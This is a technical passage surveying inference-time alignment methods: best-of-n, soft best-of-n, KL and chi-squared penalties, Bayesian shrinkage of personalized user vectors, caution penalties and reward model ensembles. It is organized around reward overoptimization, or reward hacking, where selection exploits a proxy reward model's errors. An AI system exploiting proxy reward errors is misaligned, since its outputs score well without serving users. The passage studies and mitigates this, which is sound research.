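$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The weight $\beta$ is the price of one nat of divergence, in reward points. Let $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this definition for $r$ and substituting it into the objective gives

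$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. An extra point of reward multiplies an answer's probability relative to other answers by 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and by 7.4 at $\beta = 0.5$.

In *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) use a known theorem to interpret the KL penalty as protection against a worst case. Maximizing $J$ is the same as maximizing expected reward against an adversary who can lower scores by amounts $\Delta(y)$, as long as the reference model's average of $e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}$ is at most 1. The adversary can then lower the score of an answer with probability $p$ under the reference model by at most $\beta \ln(1/p)$. At $\beta = 1$, that is 0.7 points for an answer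 the reference model gives half the time and 6.9 points for one it gives once in a thousand times. Using the KL penalty therefore amounts to assuming that the reward model may be more wrong about rarer answers.

The solution gives the highest proxy reward of any distribution with the same divergence from the reference model, but not necessarily the highest true reward. In the informality example, where the true reward was $x - 0.3x^2$ and the proxy was $x$, the solution is a normal distribution with mean $1/\beta$ and the same spread as the reference model. Its average true reward is at most 0.53 for any $\beta$, below the 0.74 that best-of-16 reached, because it still produces many answers that are much too formal or much too informal.

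### Soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-n approximates $\pi^*$ using samples. The system draws $n$ answers from the reference model and picks one at random, giving answer $i$ the probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{r_j/\beta}}$$

$\beta$ acts as a temperature. The method becomes best-of-n when $\beta$ is near zero and returns a random candidate when $\beta$ is very large. For any fixed $\beta$, the output distribution approaches $\pi^*$ as $n$ grows.

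Suppose the system has four candidates, and the reward model greatly overrates the one it likes most:

| Candidate | Proxy reward | True reward | Best-of-4 | Soft, $\beta = 0.2$ | Soft, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 0.6 | 100% | 88% | 50% |
| B | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0% | 12% | 33% |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% | 0.1% | 12% |
| D | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Average true reward | | | 0.60 | 0.74 | 1.03 |

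The higher temperature helps by moving probability from A to B. Raising it much further would not help, because the choice would become nearly random, and a random pick averages 0.90 points. Softening helps only when the proxy overrates the candidates it scores highest. If all the proxy scores had been correct, best-of-4 would have achieved 2.40 points, compared with 2.35 for Soft best-of-n at the lower temperature and 1.99 at the higher one.

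Like ARGS, Soft best-of-n depends on the scale of the scores, so the penalty used in fitting a user vector also changes the search. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, avoid this by replacing each score with its rank among the reference model's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimate the ranks from 256 answers per prompt, which is a lot of extra generation for a single query. For scores between 0 and 1, they also prove that

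$$D_{\text{KL}} \le \ln \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)e^{-1/\beta}}$$

This limit never exceeds $1/\beta$ nats, however many answers the system draws.

Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues propose, has only one setting. It draws a random number $n'$ from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, generates $n'+1$ answers and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Averaging the best-of-n density $nu^{n-1}$ over the random number of draws gives the density of the winner's rank $u$:

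$$q_\mu(u) = (\mu u + 1)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}$$

Apart from the slowly changing factor $\mu u + 1$, this is an exponential function of rank, as in the exact solution. Khalaf and colleagues calculate that Best-of-Poisson's divergence is at most 0.007 nats above the minimum for the same average rank. Plain best-of-n is nearly as good, at about 0.02 nats above the minimum with two or four draws and a negligible amount above it with 64. Best-of-Poisson's practical advantage is that its average number of draws can be any number above one.

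The same calculation shows that soft selection from a large pool of ranked answers works much like picking the best answer from a smaller pool. At a temperature of 1/64, the exact solution has an average rank of 0.984, and best-of-64 averages 0.985. Soft best-of-1,000 at that temperature would therefore return much the same answers as best-of-64, while generating about sixteen times as many candidates. With raw scores, the two methods can differ more, as the informality example shows.

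### Choosing the setting with HedgeTune

All these methods need someone to choose $n$, $\beta$ or $\mu$. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune looks for the setting where the true reward stops rising. Let $Q(u)$ again be the average true reward of answers at proxy rank $u$. Differentiating the average true reward of best-of-n with respect to $n$ gives the condition

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

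The factor $1 + n\ln u$ is positive for ranks above $e^{-1/n}$ and negative below. At 16 draws, the true reward of the top 6% of answers therefore counts in favour of more search in the integral, and that of the rest counts against it. At 64 draws, only the top 1.6% count in favour. For Soft best-of-n, the condition is that the covariance between true reward and proxy rank within a pool averages zero, with each candidate weighted by its probability of selection. Lowering the temperature further would then favour candidates that score higher but are no better.

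HedgeTune needs a set of answers with both proxy and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to ranks and solves the condition numerically once before deployment. It assumes that the true reward has at most one turning point, which isn't guaranteed. That point could also be a minimum, so a developer should compare the result against both no search and heavy search.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the approach on 60,000 answers to one prompt. They made the proxy identical to the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. When this fault affected the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n with the best temperature got about 10% more true reward than best-of-n with the same number of draws, starting at around 50 draws. Drawing fewer answers would also have produced some of that gain. With proxies trained on preference data, the tuned methods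 reached the peak of the gold score where one existed.

For a single user, the obstacle is getting the true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger reward model or a language model judge, but general-purpose judges predict individual tastes poorly, as Zhang and He found with headlines.

The user could rate answers instead. If the user's average rating is 7 out of 10 for best-of-16 and 6 for best-of-64, with a standard deviation of 2 around each average, identifying the better setting with 90% reliability takes about 14 ratings of each, or 28 in all. A user who makes fifteen comparisons during set-up would probably not also rate 28 answers to help choose between two settings. Asking the user to pick between the two winners for the same prompt is simpler, but if the 64 candidates include the 16, both settings return the same answer a quarter of the time.

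The ratings might also be more useful as training data for the user vector. A compromise is to calibrate one setting on a group of volunteers and apply it to everyone, although the best setting can differ greatly between users.

### Penalizing candidates that stand out

A system can subtract a penalty from each candidate's score $r(x,y)$ and return the candidate with the highest result. The penalty can be the KL divergence from the reference model, multiplied by a weight $\beta$. For a method that always returns the answer $y$, this divergence is $-\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, so the system returns the candidate with the highest $r(x,y) + \beta \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$.

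In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) found that adding a KL term to the reward rarely improves on best-of-n. Across 128 sampled answers to one question about Broadway actors, the KL term ranged from 627 to 5,870 nats. Such large differences can outweigh the reward, and they have little to do with meaning. For example, "I will" and "I'll" have different probabilities, although readers would hardly notice the change.

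Their alternative compares meanings. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector $e(y)$, and the system returns the candidate that maximizes

$$r(x,y) + \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{y'} \cos\big(e(y), e(y')\big)$$

where the sum runs over the whole pool. The added term is the objective of minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older method that returns the candidate most similar to the others. Jinnai and colleagues prove that maximizing this term also minimizes a Wasserstein distance, the least total cost of moving probability from one distribution to another. If the system always returns $y$, all the probability has to move between $y$ and the pool, so the cost is the average dissimilarity.

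Ichihara and colleagues compared these penalties with plain best-of-n, using 128 candidates per prompt. They tuned each penalty on 1,000 other prompts, with a gold reward model as the judge. The table gives win rates against best-of-n on prompts that test harmlessness, counting ties as half a win.

| Proxy reward model | Rank correlation with gold | Random pick | Similarity only, no reward | Reward + KL | Reward + similarity |
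|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP-Large | 0.09 | 52.7% | 57.4% | 46.9% | 62.2% |
| SHP-XL | 0.14 | 46.3% | 50.7% | 40.4% | 57.1% |
| PairRM | 0.36 | 28.0% | 42.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| OASST | 0.37 | 26.7% | 40.8% | 48.2% | 52.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.60 | 7.1% | 14.8% | 47.4% | 49.9% |

The similarity term helped a lot only when the reward model was nearly useless, as with SHP-Large, where even a random pick beat best-of-n. On the two other sets of prompts, which test helpfulness and general instructions, the term's win rates were between 49.0% and 52.5%, so it did little harm but barely improved results with a mediocre reward model.

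The KL penalty did not beat best-of-n in any of the fifteen comparisons, and tuning always selected the smallest weight available. The SHP models' scores seem to cover a much narrower range than OASST's, so even that weight was probably too large for them. Ichihara and colleagues also tested a version that samples from the penalized distribution, and it often did worse than choosing a candidate at random. This may be partly because the candidates already come from the reference model, so weighting them by their reference probabilities favours common answers a second time.

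Another variant subtracts $\beta/|y|$, where $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens, and so favours longer answers. It matched or beat best-of-n in fourteen of fifteen comparisons, by up to 4.8 points. But the gold judge may have the common bias towards longer answers.

Jinnai and colleagues found that about ten prompts were enough to tune the similarity penalty so that it beat best-of-n and came close to the best weight. However, each prompt had 128 candidate answers and a gold model to score them. To tune the penalty for one user, a developer would need that user's rating of every answer that at least one penalty weight would select.

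Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that comparing every pair of candidates takes too much computation as $n$ grows. With cosine similarity, the system can avoid these comparisons by scaling each embedding to length one, averaging the scaled embeddings, and taking each candidate's dot product with the average. The computation then grows only in proportion to $n$.

### A guarantee that more draws don't weaken

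None of these results rules out a fall in true reward as $n$ grows. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask what any method can guarantee when the reward model $\hat r$ has a known average error on the reference model's answers:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big]$$

Here $r^*$ is the true reward, and both rewards lie between 0 and a fixed maximum. The guarantee also depends on how often the reference model produces the answers one would like to get. For a target distribution $\pi$, the coverage coefficient is

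$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

If the target consists of the reference model's answers in one style, which makes up a fraction $p$ of its output, the coverage coefficient is $1/p$. A larger coefficient means worse coverage.

A small average error can hide a large error on rare answers. If the typical error is $\varepsilon$ and all of it falls on a fraction $1/C$ of the reference model's output, the error there is $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any selection method and any coefficient $C$ of at least 16 that some target can reach, there are reward functions and a target for which the method's true reward is at least $\tfrac14\,\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$ below the target's. With $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the loss is at least 0.25 points, however much computation the method uses.

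The same quantities limit how much a search can overstate its results. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, any output distribution $\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*] \le \varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi}}$$

For best-of-n without tied scores, $C^\pi = n^2/(2n-1)$, or about $n/2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the possible overstatement is 0.29 points at 16 draws and 0.57 at 64. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal only under a stricter coverage condition, which limits the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for every answer, not just on average. Past a threshold, more draws make best-of-n perform worse.

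Their own method, InferenceTimePessimism, penalizes the chi-squared divergence, which equals $C^\pi - 1$. If the penalty is $\beta/2$ times this divergence, the solution is

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y) - \tau}{\beta}\right)$$

where the cutoff $\tau$ makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer's probability rises in proportion to its score above the cutoff instead of exponentially. For scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, no answer can become more than 11 times as likely as before, whereas the KL solution allows a factor of up to 22,000. The method approximates this distribution by rejection sampling, which draws candidates and accepts some of them at random.

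Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\beta$, their method matches the best possible guarantee up to constants, and that the guarantee doesn't worsen as $n$ grows. On grade-school math problems, the performance of best-of-n rose and then fell as they increased $n$, while that of their method levelled off. But the suitable $\beta$ depends on the reward model's error and on coverage, and a developer doesn't know either of these for a new user.

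### What smoothing guarantees

Aminian and colleagues derive a similar guarantee for Soft best-of-n. They use ranks between 0 and 1 for both rewards and assume that some possible answer attains the maximum of each. Let $C_t$ be one divided by the probability that the reference model gives an answer with the highest true reward, and $C_p$ the same for the proxy. The shortfall in true reward from the best possible answer is then at most

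$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_\beta}\,\big(\sqrt{C_p} + \sqrt{C_t}\big) + \sqrt{2\ln\left(1 + \frac{C_p - 1}{n}\right)} + \beta \ln C_t$$

The error $\varepsilon_\beta$ is an average of squared errors that gives large ones more weight as the temperature falls. At high temperatures it is close to the ordinary mean. As the temperature approaches zero, the method becomes best-of-n and $\varepsilon_\beta$ approaches the largest squared error on any possible answer. Smoothing therefore shrinks the error term but adds the term $\beta\ln C_t$. If the reward model makes a few large errors, some intermediate temperature can have a better guarantee than best-of-n.

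A smaller upper bound on the shortfall doesn't prove better performance, and this bound is often too loose to be useful. If the best answers have a probability of one in a million, $\sqrt{C_p} + \sqrt{C_t}$ is 2,000. Since the shortfall can't exceed 1, the bound is then informative only when $\sqrt{\varepsilon_\beta}$ is below 0.0005.

Aminian and colleagues also ran an experiment with prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, using a language model as the judge. With a weak reward model, best-of-n performed worse at large $n$, and smoothing reduced the decline. The effect was small, with normalized harmlessness scores between roughly 0.48 and 0.52.

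### Win rates and a simpler rule

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that expected reward is the wrong standard when people supply only comparisons. They measure success by the win rate, the chance that the user prefers the selected answer to a random one from the reference model. They measure reward model error by $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, which is how often the proxy and the true reward disagree about which of two random answers is better. Rescaling the scores changes neither measure.

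To describe coverage, they use the part of a target distribution that remains out of reach if no answer may become more than $k$ times as likely as under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{E}_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\max\left(0,\ \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - k\right)\right]$$

Up to a constant factor, the win rate of best-of-n falls short of the target's by at most

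$$n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} \ln(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}) + \mathcal{E}_{n/\ln(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})}(\pi)$$

Drawing more samples covers more of the target but gives the reward model's errors more influence. Sriraman and Block also prove that no method can do better in every case, apart from the logarithmic factor. Best-of-n is therefore close to optimal when $n$ is well chosen, but it can still lead to reward hacking when $n$ is too large.

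This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, because one paper measures win rate and the other expected reward. A win rate counts a disastrous answer and a slightly worse answer equally, as one loss each. Expected reward is the better measure for a user who minds an occasional disaster. A result that is optimal in the worst case can also still be poor. If a personalized reward model misranks a third of pairs, the error term with three or more draws exceeds 1, which is the most a win rate can fall short by.

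Sriraman and Block's remedy for reward hacking is much simpler than rejection sampling. The developer fixes a number $k$, and the system draws $n$ answers and returns one at random from the $n/k$ (rounded up) with the highest scores. With $k = 16$, it returns the best of 16 answers, a random one of the top four of 64, or a random one of the top 100 of 1,600. Drawing more answers makes the estimate of the top sixteenth more accurate without favouring the highest-scoring answers within it. The guarantee has an error term of $k\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, which doesn't grow with $n$.

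In the informality example, this rule with $k = 16$ approaches a true reward of 0.76 as $n$ grows, while best-of-256 falls to 0.38. But with $k = 256$ the rule would approach 0.30, so choosing $k$ is as hard as choosing $n$. Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual choice wherever a developer can stop at a good $n$. They also construct cases in which the chi-squared method's shortfall in win rate is arbitrarily many times larger than their rule's, even when both use their best settings.

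### Is the penalty just an early stop?

Yu and colleagues doubt that a KL penalty adds much to best-of-n. They call best-of-n "already effectively KL-regularized" because its divergence grows so slowly with $n$, and they think this explains why Khalaf and colleagues' methods improve on it so little. They also consider the chi-squared penalty too conservative, because it treats all unfamiliar answers alike, whether or not the reward model overrates them. Sriraman and Block add that in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, best-of-n with the best $n$ mostly beat the chi-squared method, either by giving better results or by using less computation. Block also co-wrote the Yu and Huang papers, so this is partly a reassessment of earlier work.

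Low divergence doesn't make best-of-n safe, though. In the informality example, increasing the number of draws from 16 to 256 erased about a third of best-of-n's gain over a single draw, although the divergence stayed below 5 nats.

Gao and colleagues found much the same about penalties in reinforcement learning. A KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much like stopping training early, but didn't raise the gold score reached at a given KL divergence. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, so they set the penalty to zero in their other experiments. They warn that this result could be sensitive to training settings. Their training algorithm also limits how far each update moves the model from its recent versions. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, but they couldn't explain why.

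If a penalty works like early stopping, it helps only when we know roughly where to stop. In best-of-n, drawing fewer answers has a similar effect and saves computation. Token-level guidance is different because its divergence adds up over the whole answer, and the reference model's log-probability is often the main thing keeping the text fluent.

### What closeness costs a user with unusual tastes

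A penalty on distance from the reference model applies equally to answers that are rare because they are bad and answers that are rare because few people want them. If a user's favourite style makes up a fraction $p$ of the reference model's output, always returning that style requires a divergence of at least $\ln(1/p)$. That is 1.2 nats if the style makes up 30% of the output and 4.6 nats if it makes up 1%.

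Suppose a typical user's favourite style makes up 30% of the output and an unusual user's makes up 1%. For both users, the favourite style has a proxy reward and a true reward of 3. Another 0.1% of answers contain a flaw that the reward model wrongly rewards, so they have a proxy reward of 6 but a true reward of −3. All other answers score 0 on both. The table gives the average true reward and, in brackets, the probability of getting the favourite style and the probability of getting a flawed answer.

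| Method | Typical user | Unusual user |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.90 (30%, 0.1%) | 0.03 (1%, 0.1%) |
| KL solution, $\beta = 2$ | 1.93 (65%, 1%) | 0.07 (4%, 2%) |
| KL solution, $\beta = 1$ | 2.37 (85%, 6%) | −0.38 (13%, 25%) |
| Best-of-15 | 2.90 (98%, 1%) | 0.37 (14%, 1%) |
| Best-of-170 | 2.06 (84%, 16%) | 1.60 (69%, 16%) |

A penalty weight of 1 is about right for the typical user, but it leaves the unusual user worse off than with no search. The unusual user gets no more than about 0.07 points at any weight. A strong penalty suppresses the style this user prefers along with the flawed answers, and a weak one lets flawed answers dominate the output.

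Best-of-n does better here because its choice doesn't depend on how far the flawed answers outscore the others. If the flawed answers had scored only 3, a weak KL penalty would have served the unusual user well, producing ten answers in the favourite style for every flawed one. But a single $n$ is still a compromise, since about 15 draws are ideal for the typical user and about 170 for the unusual one. A service that sets $n$ by average satisfaction will choose a number close to what suits the majority.

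The theoretical guarantees show the same disparity. Aminian and colleagues' bound loosens as the user's ideal answers become rarer. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, the coverage coefficient is 100 for the unusual user's favourite style and 3.3 for the typical user's, so the same average error in the reward model can reduce the quality of the unusual user's answers by about five times as much. The similarity penalty has a related problem because an answer in an unusual style resembles few others in the pool. Jinnai and colleagues motivate their method partly by differences in preferences between cultures and individuals, but their penalty pulls everyone's answers towards the reference model's typical answer.

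Changing the reference model's output may work better than adjusting the penalty. If examples of the user's writing in the prompt raised the share of the favourite style from 1% to 30%, the unusual user in the table would get the same results as the typical user. Zhang and He's system used such examples, although they did not test whether users with unusual tastes benefited more than others.

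## Discounting scores the reward model cannot support

A penalty on distance from the reference model treats all rare answers alike, even when good evidence supports the reward model's scores for some of them. An alternative is to discount high scores that are based on little evidence.

### Scores that stay accurate after selection

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the problem for business decisions. As in the winner's curse, the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if each estimate is right on average. With three equally good options, the average shortfall, or disappointment, is 0.85 times the standard deviation of the estimates. Disappointment shrinks when the options differ, but more slowly than the paper first reported. A 2007 correction raised it from 0.22 to 0.54 for three options spaced one standard deviation apart.

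Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $R_i$ be the true reward of option $i$ and $S_i$ its estimate. Let $w$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the option that is truly best. Then $S_w \ge S_b$ and $R_w \le R_b$, so

$$S_w - R_w \ge S_b - R_b$$

The right-hand side is zero on average because the estimates are unbiased and $b$ doesn't depend on them, so the average disappointment on the left can't be negative.

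Smith and Winkler's remedy is to score each option by its expected true reward given everything the chooser knows. For a personalized system, let $D$ be the user's comparisons, the prompt and the candidate answers, and let $s_i = \mathbb{E}[R_i \mid D]$. Calculating $s_i$ requires a prior, which is a distribution of tastes assumed before seeing this user's choices. $D$ determines every score and therefore the winner $w$, so

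$$\mathbb{E}[R_w \mid D] = s_w \quad\text{and hence}\quad \mathbb{E}[R_w] = \mathbb{E}[s_w]$$

The chosen candidate's expected true reward equals its score, no matter how many candidates the system compared. Ordinary unbiased estimates lack this property because they are correct on average for a given true reward, and the system doesn't know the true rewards when it chooses.

No other candidate in the pool has a higher expected true reward than the one with the highest $s_i$, and adding candidates can only raise that maximum. If the prior and the model of how users choose were both correct, best-of-n would therefore never overoptimize.

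Shrinkage often corrects the score without changing the choice. If noise has three times the variance of the true reward, the correction divides every score by four, which keeps them in the same order. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, makes the same point about decisions generally, saying that the chooser expects too much but doesn't decide badly.

Shrinkage can change which candidate is chosen when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose true rewards have mean 0 and variance 1. One candidate scores 2.0 with an error variance of 0.25, and another scores 2.6 with an error variance of 3. Shrinkage multiplies the first score by $1/1.25$ and the second by $1/4$, which gives 1.6 and 0.65, so the first candidate now ranks higher.

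### Pulling a user vector toward the average

Ben-Haim's objection to the remedy is that someone has to supply the probabilities. A personalized system has an advantage here because other users' choices show how tastes vary. The usual penalty on large weights, $\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\lambda\rVert^2$, is already equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero with variance $1/\gamma$. Replacing it with $\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\lambda-\mu\rVert^2$ pulls the user's weights toward the population average $\mu$ instead. (Fitting this way finds the most probable vector rather than the average one, and the two can differ when there are few comparisons.)

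For a single weight, such as the one on informality, the estimate is approximately

$$\hat\lambda = (1-c)\,\mu + c\,\lambda_{\text{own}}, \qquad c = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

where $\lambda_{\text{own}}$ is the estimate from the user's own comparisons, $s$ is its standard error, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the weight among users. Suppose that $s = 2.5/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ comparisons, which matches the earlier figure of about 1.1 for five. Suppose also that 95% of users have weights around 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the other 5% dislike informality and have weights around −1, with the same spread.

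The table compares a prior that describes only the majority with one that describes both groups. The typical user has a true weight of 1.5 and the minority user −1. To isolate the effect of the prior, the table assumes that each user's own comparisons give exactly the true weight.

| Comparisons | Share of the estimate from the user's own data | Typical user, majority prior | Minority user, majority prior | Minority user, two-group prior |
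|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| 15 | 38% | 1.19 | 0.25 | −0.39 |
| 100 | 80% | 1.40 | −0.60 | −0.99 |

After fifteen comparisons, the majority prior keeps the estimated weight on informality positive for the minority user, who dislikes informality. If informality were the only feature, best-of-n would then return the most informal answer in the pool. Allowing for chance in the user's choices, this would happen about 85% of the time, compared with about 6% without shrinkage.

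With the two-group prior, the probability that this user belongs to the minority reaches 51% after fifteen comparisons, and the weight turns negative. After five comparisons the weight is still positive, even though the prior is correct. A correct prior makes scores right on average over everyone who might have made the same five choices, most of whom belong to the majority, but it doesn't make them right for each group.

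A simpler fix is to widen the single prior until it fits all users, with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.66. The minority user's weight is then about −0.08 after fifteen comparisons, but the majority's estimates become noisier. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), which is about online experiments, gives each experiment its own prior variance, so the amount of shrinkage can vary. The same approach could shrink a user's estimate less when their choices clearly differ from the average.

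### Caution

Shrinkage handles only the uncertainty that the user model represents. It can't correct a linear score that keeps rising as a feature increases past the point the user likes. Such errors matter most for unusual answers, so one approach is to lower the scores of answers unlike those the reward model normally evaluates.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu and colleagues do this with a method they call caution. It reverses a technique from reinforcement learning in which an agent earns a bonus for reaching situations it predicts badly. They take the internal features $T(x,y)$ that a frozen reward model computes at one of its layers. They then train a second network $P$ to reproduce these features on ordinary answers from the reference model, which requires prompts but no preference labels. On unfamiliar answers, $P$ should make larger errors. The system returns the candidate with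 the highest

$$\hat r(x,y) - \kappa\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Yu and colleagues tested caution with a three-billion-parameter language model on tasks where a program can check the answers. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K's grade-school math problems and drew between 1 and 512 answers per problem. Each table cell gives the highest accuracy at any number of draws, followed by the accuracy at 512 draws.

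| Test | Reward only | Reward minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline in accuracy and also raised the peak. In Yu and colleagues' results, accuracy with caution still fell 1.5 percentage points from its peak, although they describe it as rising throughout. The 15.5% improvement they report is relative, and compares caution's best accuracy with the reward model's accuracy at 512 draws. When both used 512 draws, caution was 9.6 percentage points more accurate.

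On the two other tests, ignoring the reward model and returning the most familiar answer worked better than combining reward and penalty. The penalty still helped on prompts unlike those the predictor had seen, but the reward model made results worse on those two tests.

When the predictor learned to reproduce a random network's features instead of the reward model's, the best accuracy on GSM8K never exceeded the reward model's own, although the decline was smaller. A larger predictor reproduced the reward model's features better but made caution work slightly worse. Yu and colleagues think it also reproduced the features of unfamiliar answers too well.

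### Unfamiliar or wrongly scored?

In one example from Yu and colleagues, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required final line. The penalty moved it to 996th place. In another of their examples, the penalty raised a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th place to first. Some of the improvement may therefore come from avoiding badly formatted answers, which are unusual and also likely to be wrong.

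For personal taste, however, the most familiar answer isn't more likely to be right when a user has unusual preferences. If 1% of the reference model's answers are in the style a user loves, the predictor has been trained on few of them, and the penalty may lower their scores even when the user vector scores them correctly. Selecting by the penalty alone would give everyone much the same ordinary answer.

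Familiar answers can also have unreliable scores. In the earlier example, a user compared five pairs in which the short answer was always the informal one. With a penalty weight of $\gamma = 1$, the fitted model gives a score of 0.9 relative to an average answer, with a standard deviation of 0.8, to an answer that is one point shorter and one point more informal. It gives a score of 0, with a standard deviation of 1.4, to an answer that is one point shorter but one point more formal. The second score is much less certain because the user never had to choose between brevity and informality. If both kinds of answer are equally common, a predictor shared by all users would penalize them equally.

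Uncertainty about the user vector can be turned into a penalty of its own. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the estimated weights, the standard deviation of an answer's score is

$$\sqrt{\phi(x,y)^\top\, \Sigma\, \phi(x,y)}$$

where the features are measured relative to an average answer. Subtracting one standard deviation would give the two answers 0.1 and −1.4. The cost of storing $\Sigma$ is small, since six features require only 21 numbers.

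This penalty doesn't prevent overoptimization by itself. An answer that goes three times as far in being short and informal gets three times the score and three times the penalty, so its adjusted score is 0.3, compared with 0.1 for the first answer. The search would still choose the most extreme answer. Caution might penalize that answer for being unfamiliar, so the two penalties could complement each other.

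Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats best-of-n in a simplified model where the true reward depends on a few familiar features. The proof assumes that the learned reward is correct about these features, though it may be wrong about everything else. A faulty user vector violates this assumption because it puts the wrong weights on familiar features such as length.

Any such penalty also lowers the average result if the prior is correct, because the expected true reward is then already the best score for selection. A penalty makes sense as protection against a wrong prior, or for a user who minds a bad answer more than they enjoy a good one.

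### Ensembles

An older way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ of an ensemble:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad \min_i r_i, \qquad \bar r - \kappa\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$$

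The mean still rewards an answer that one member greatly overrates. The minimum is high only when every member gives the answer a high score, and the last formula penalizes disagreement by subtracting a multiple of the variance. The table applies these formulas to three candidates with $\kappa = 0.5$.

| Candidate | Scores from five models | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance penalty | True reward |
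|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 4.0, 4.2, 0.5, 3.8, 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| C | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

If the choice is between A and B, the mean picks B and the two conservative rules correctly pick A. If C is also in the pool, all three rules pick C, because the members share the same error.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same synthetic preferences, with different random seeds, and ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples. Taking the minimum of the five scores or penalizing their variance led to no overoptimization, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Taking the mean did lead to overoptimization with those noisy labels. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final gold score over the average single model by about 30% with accurate labels and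 75% with noisy ones.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more cautious conclusion using preferences from people. They trained 25 reward models for each task and size, combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. The models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs, yet two with different pretraining seeds picked different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time. Ensembles with varied pretraining also worked better. For summaries, the winning answers beat unsearched ones 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% when only the fine-tuning seeds varied and 85.3% for a single model. (A larger reward model served as judge.)

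Eisenstein and colleagues found that even reward models with varied pretraining shared errors, though they showed this with reinforcement learning rather than best-of-n. When they trained a language model against an ensemble for helpfulness, about half its answers were lists, compared with about 8% of answers in the preference data. Every reward model in the ensemble overrated the errors the researchers examined, so averaging the scores couldn't remove them.

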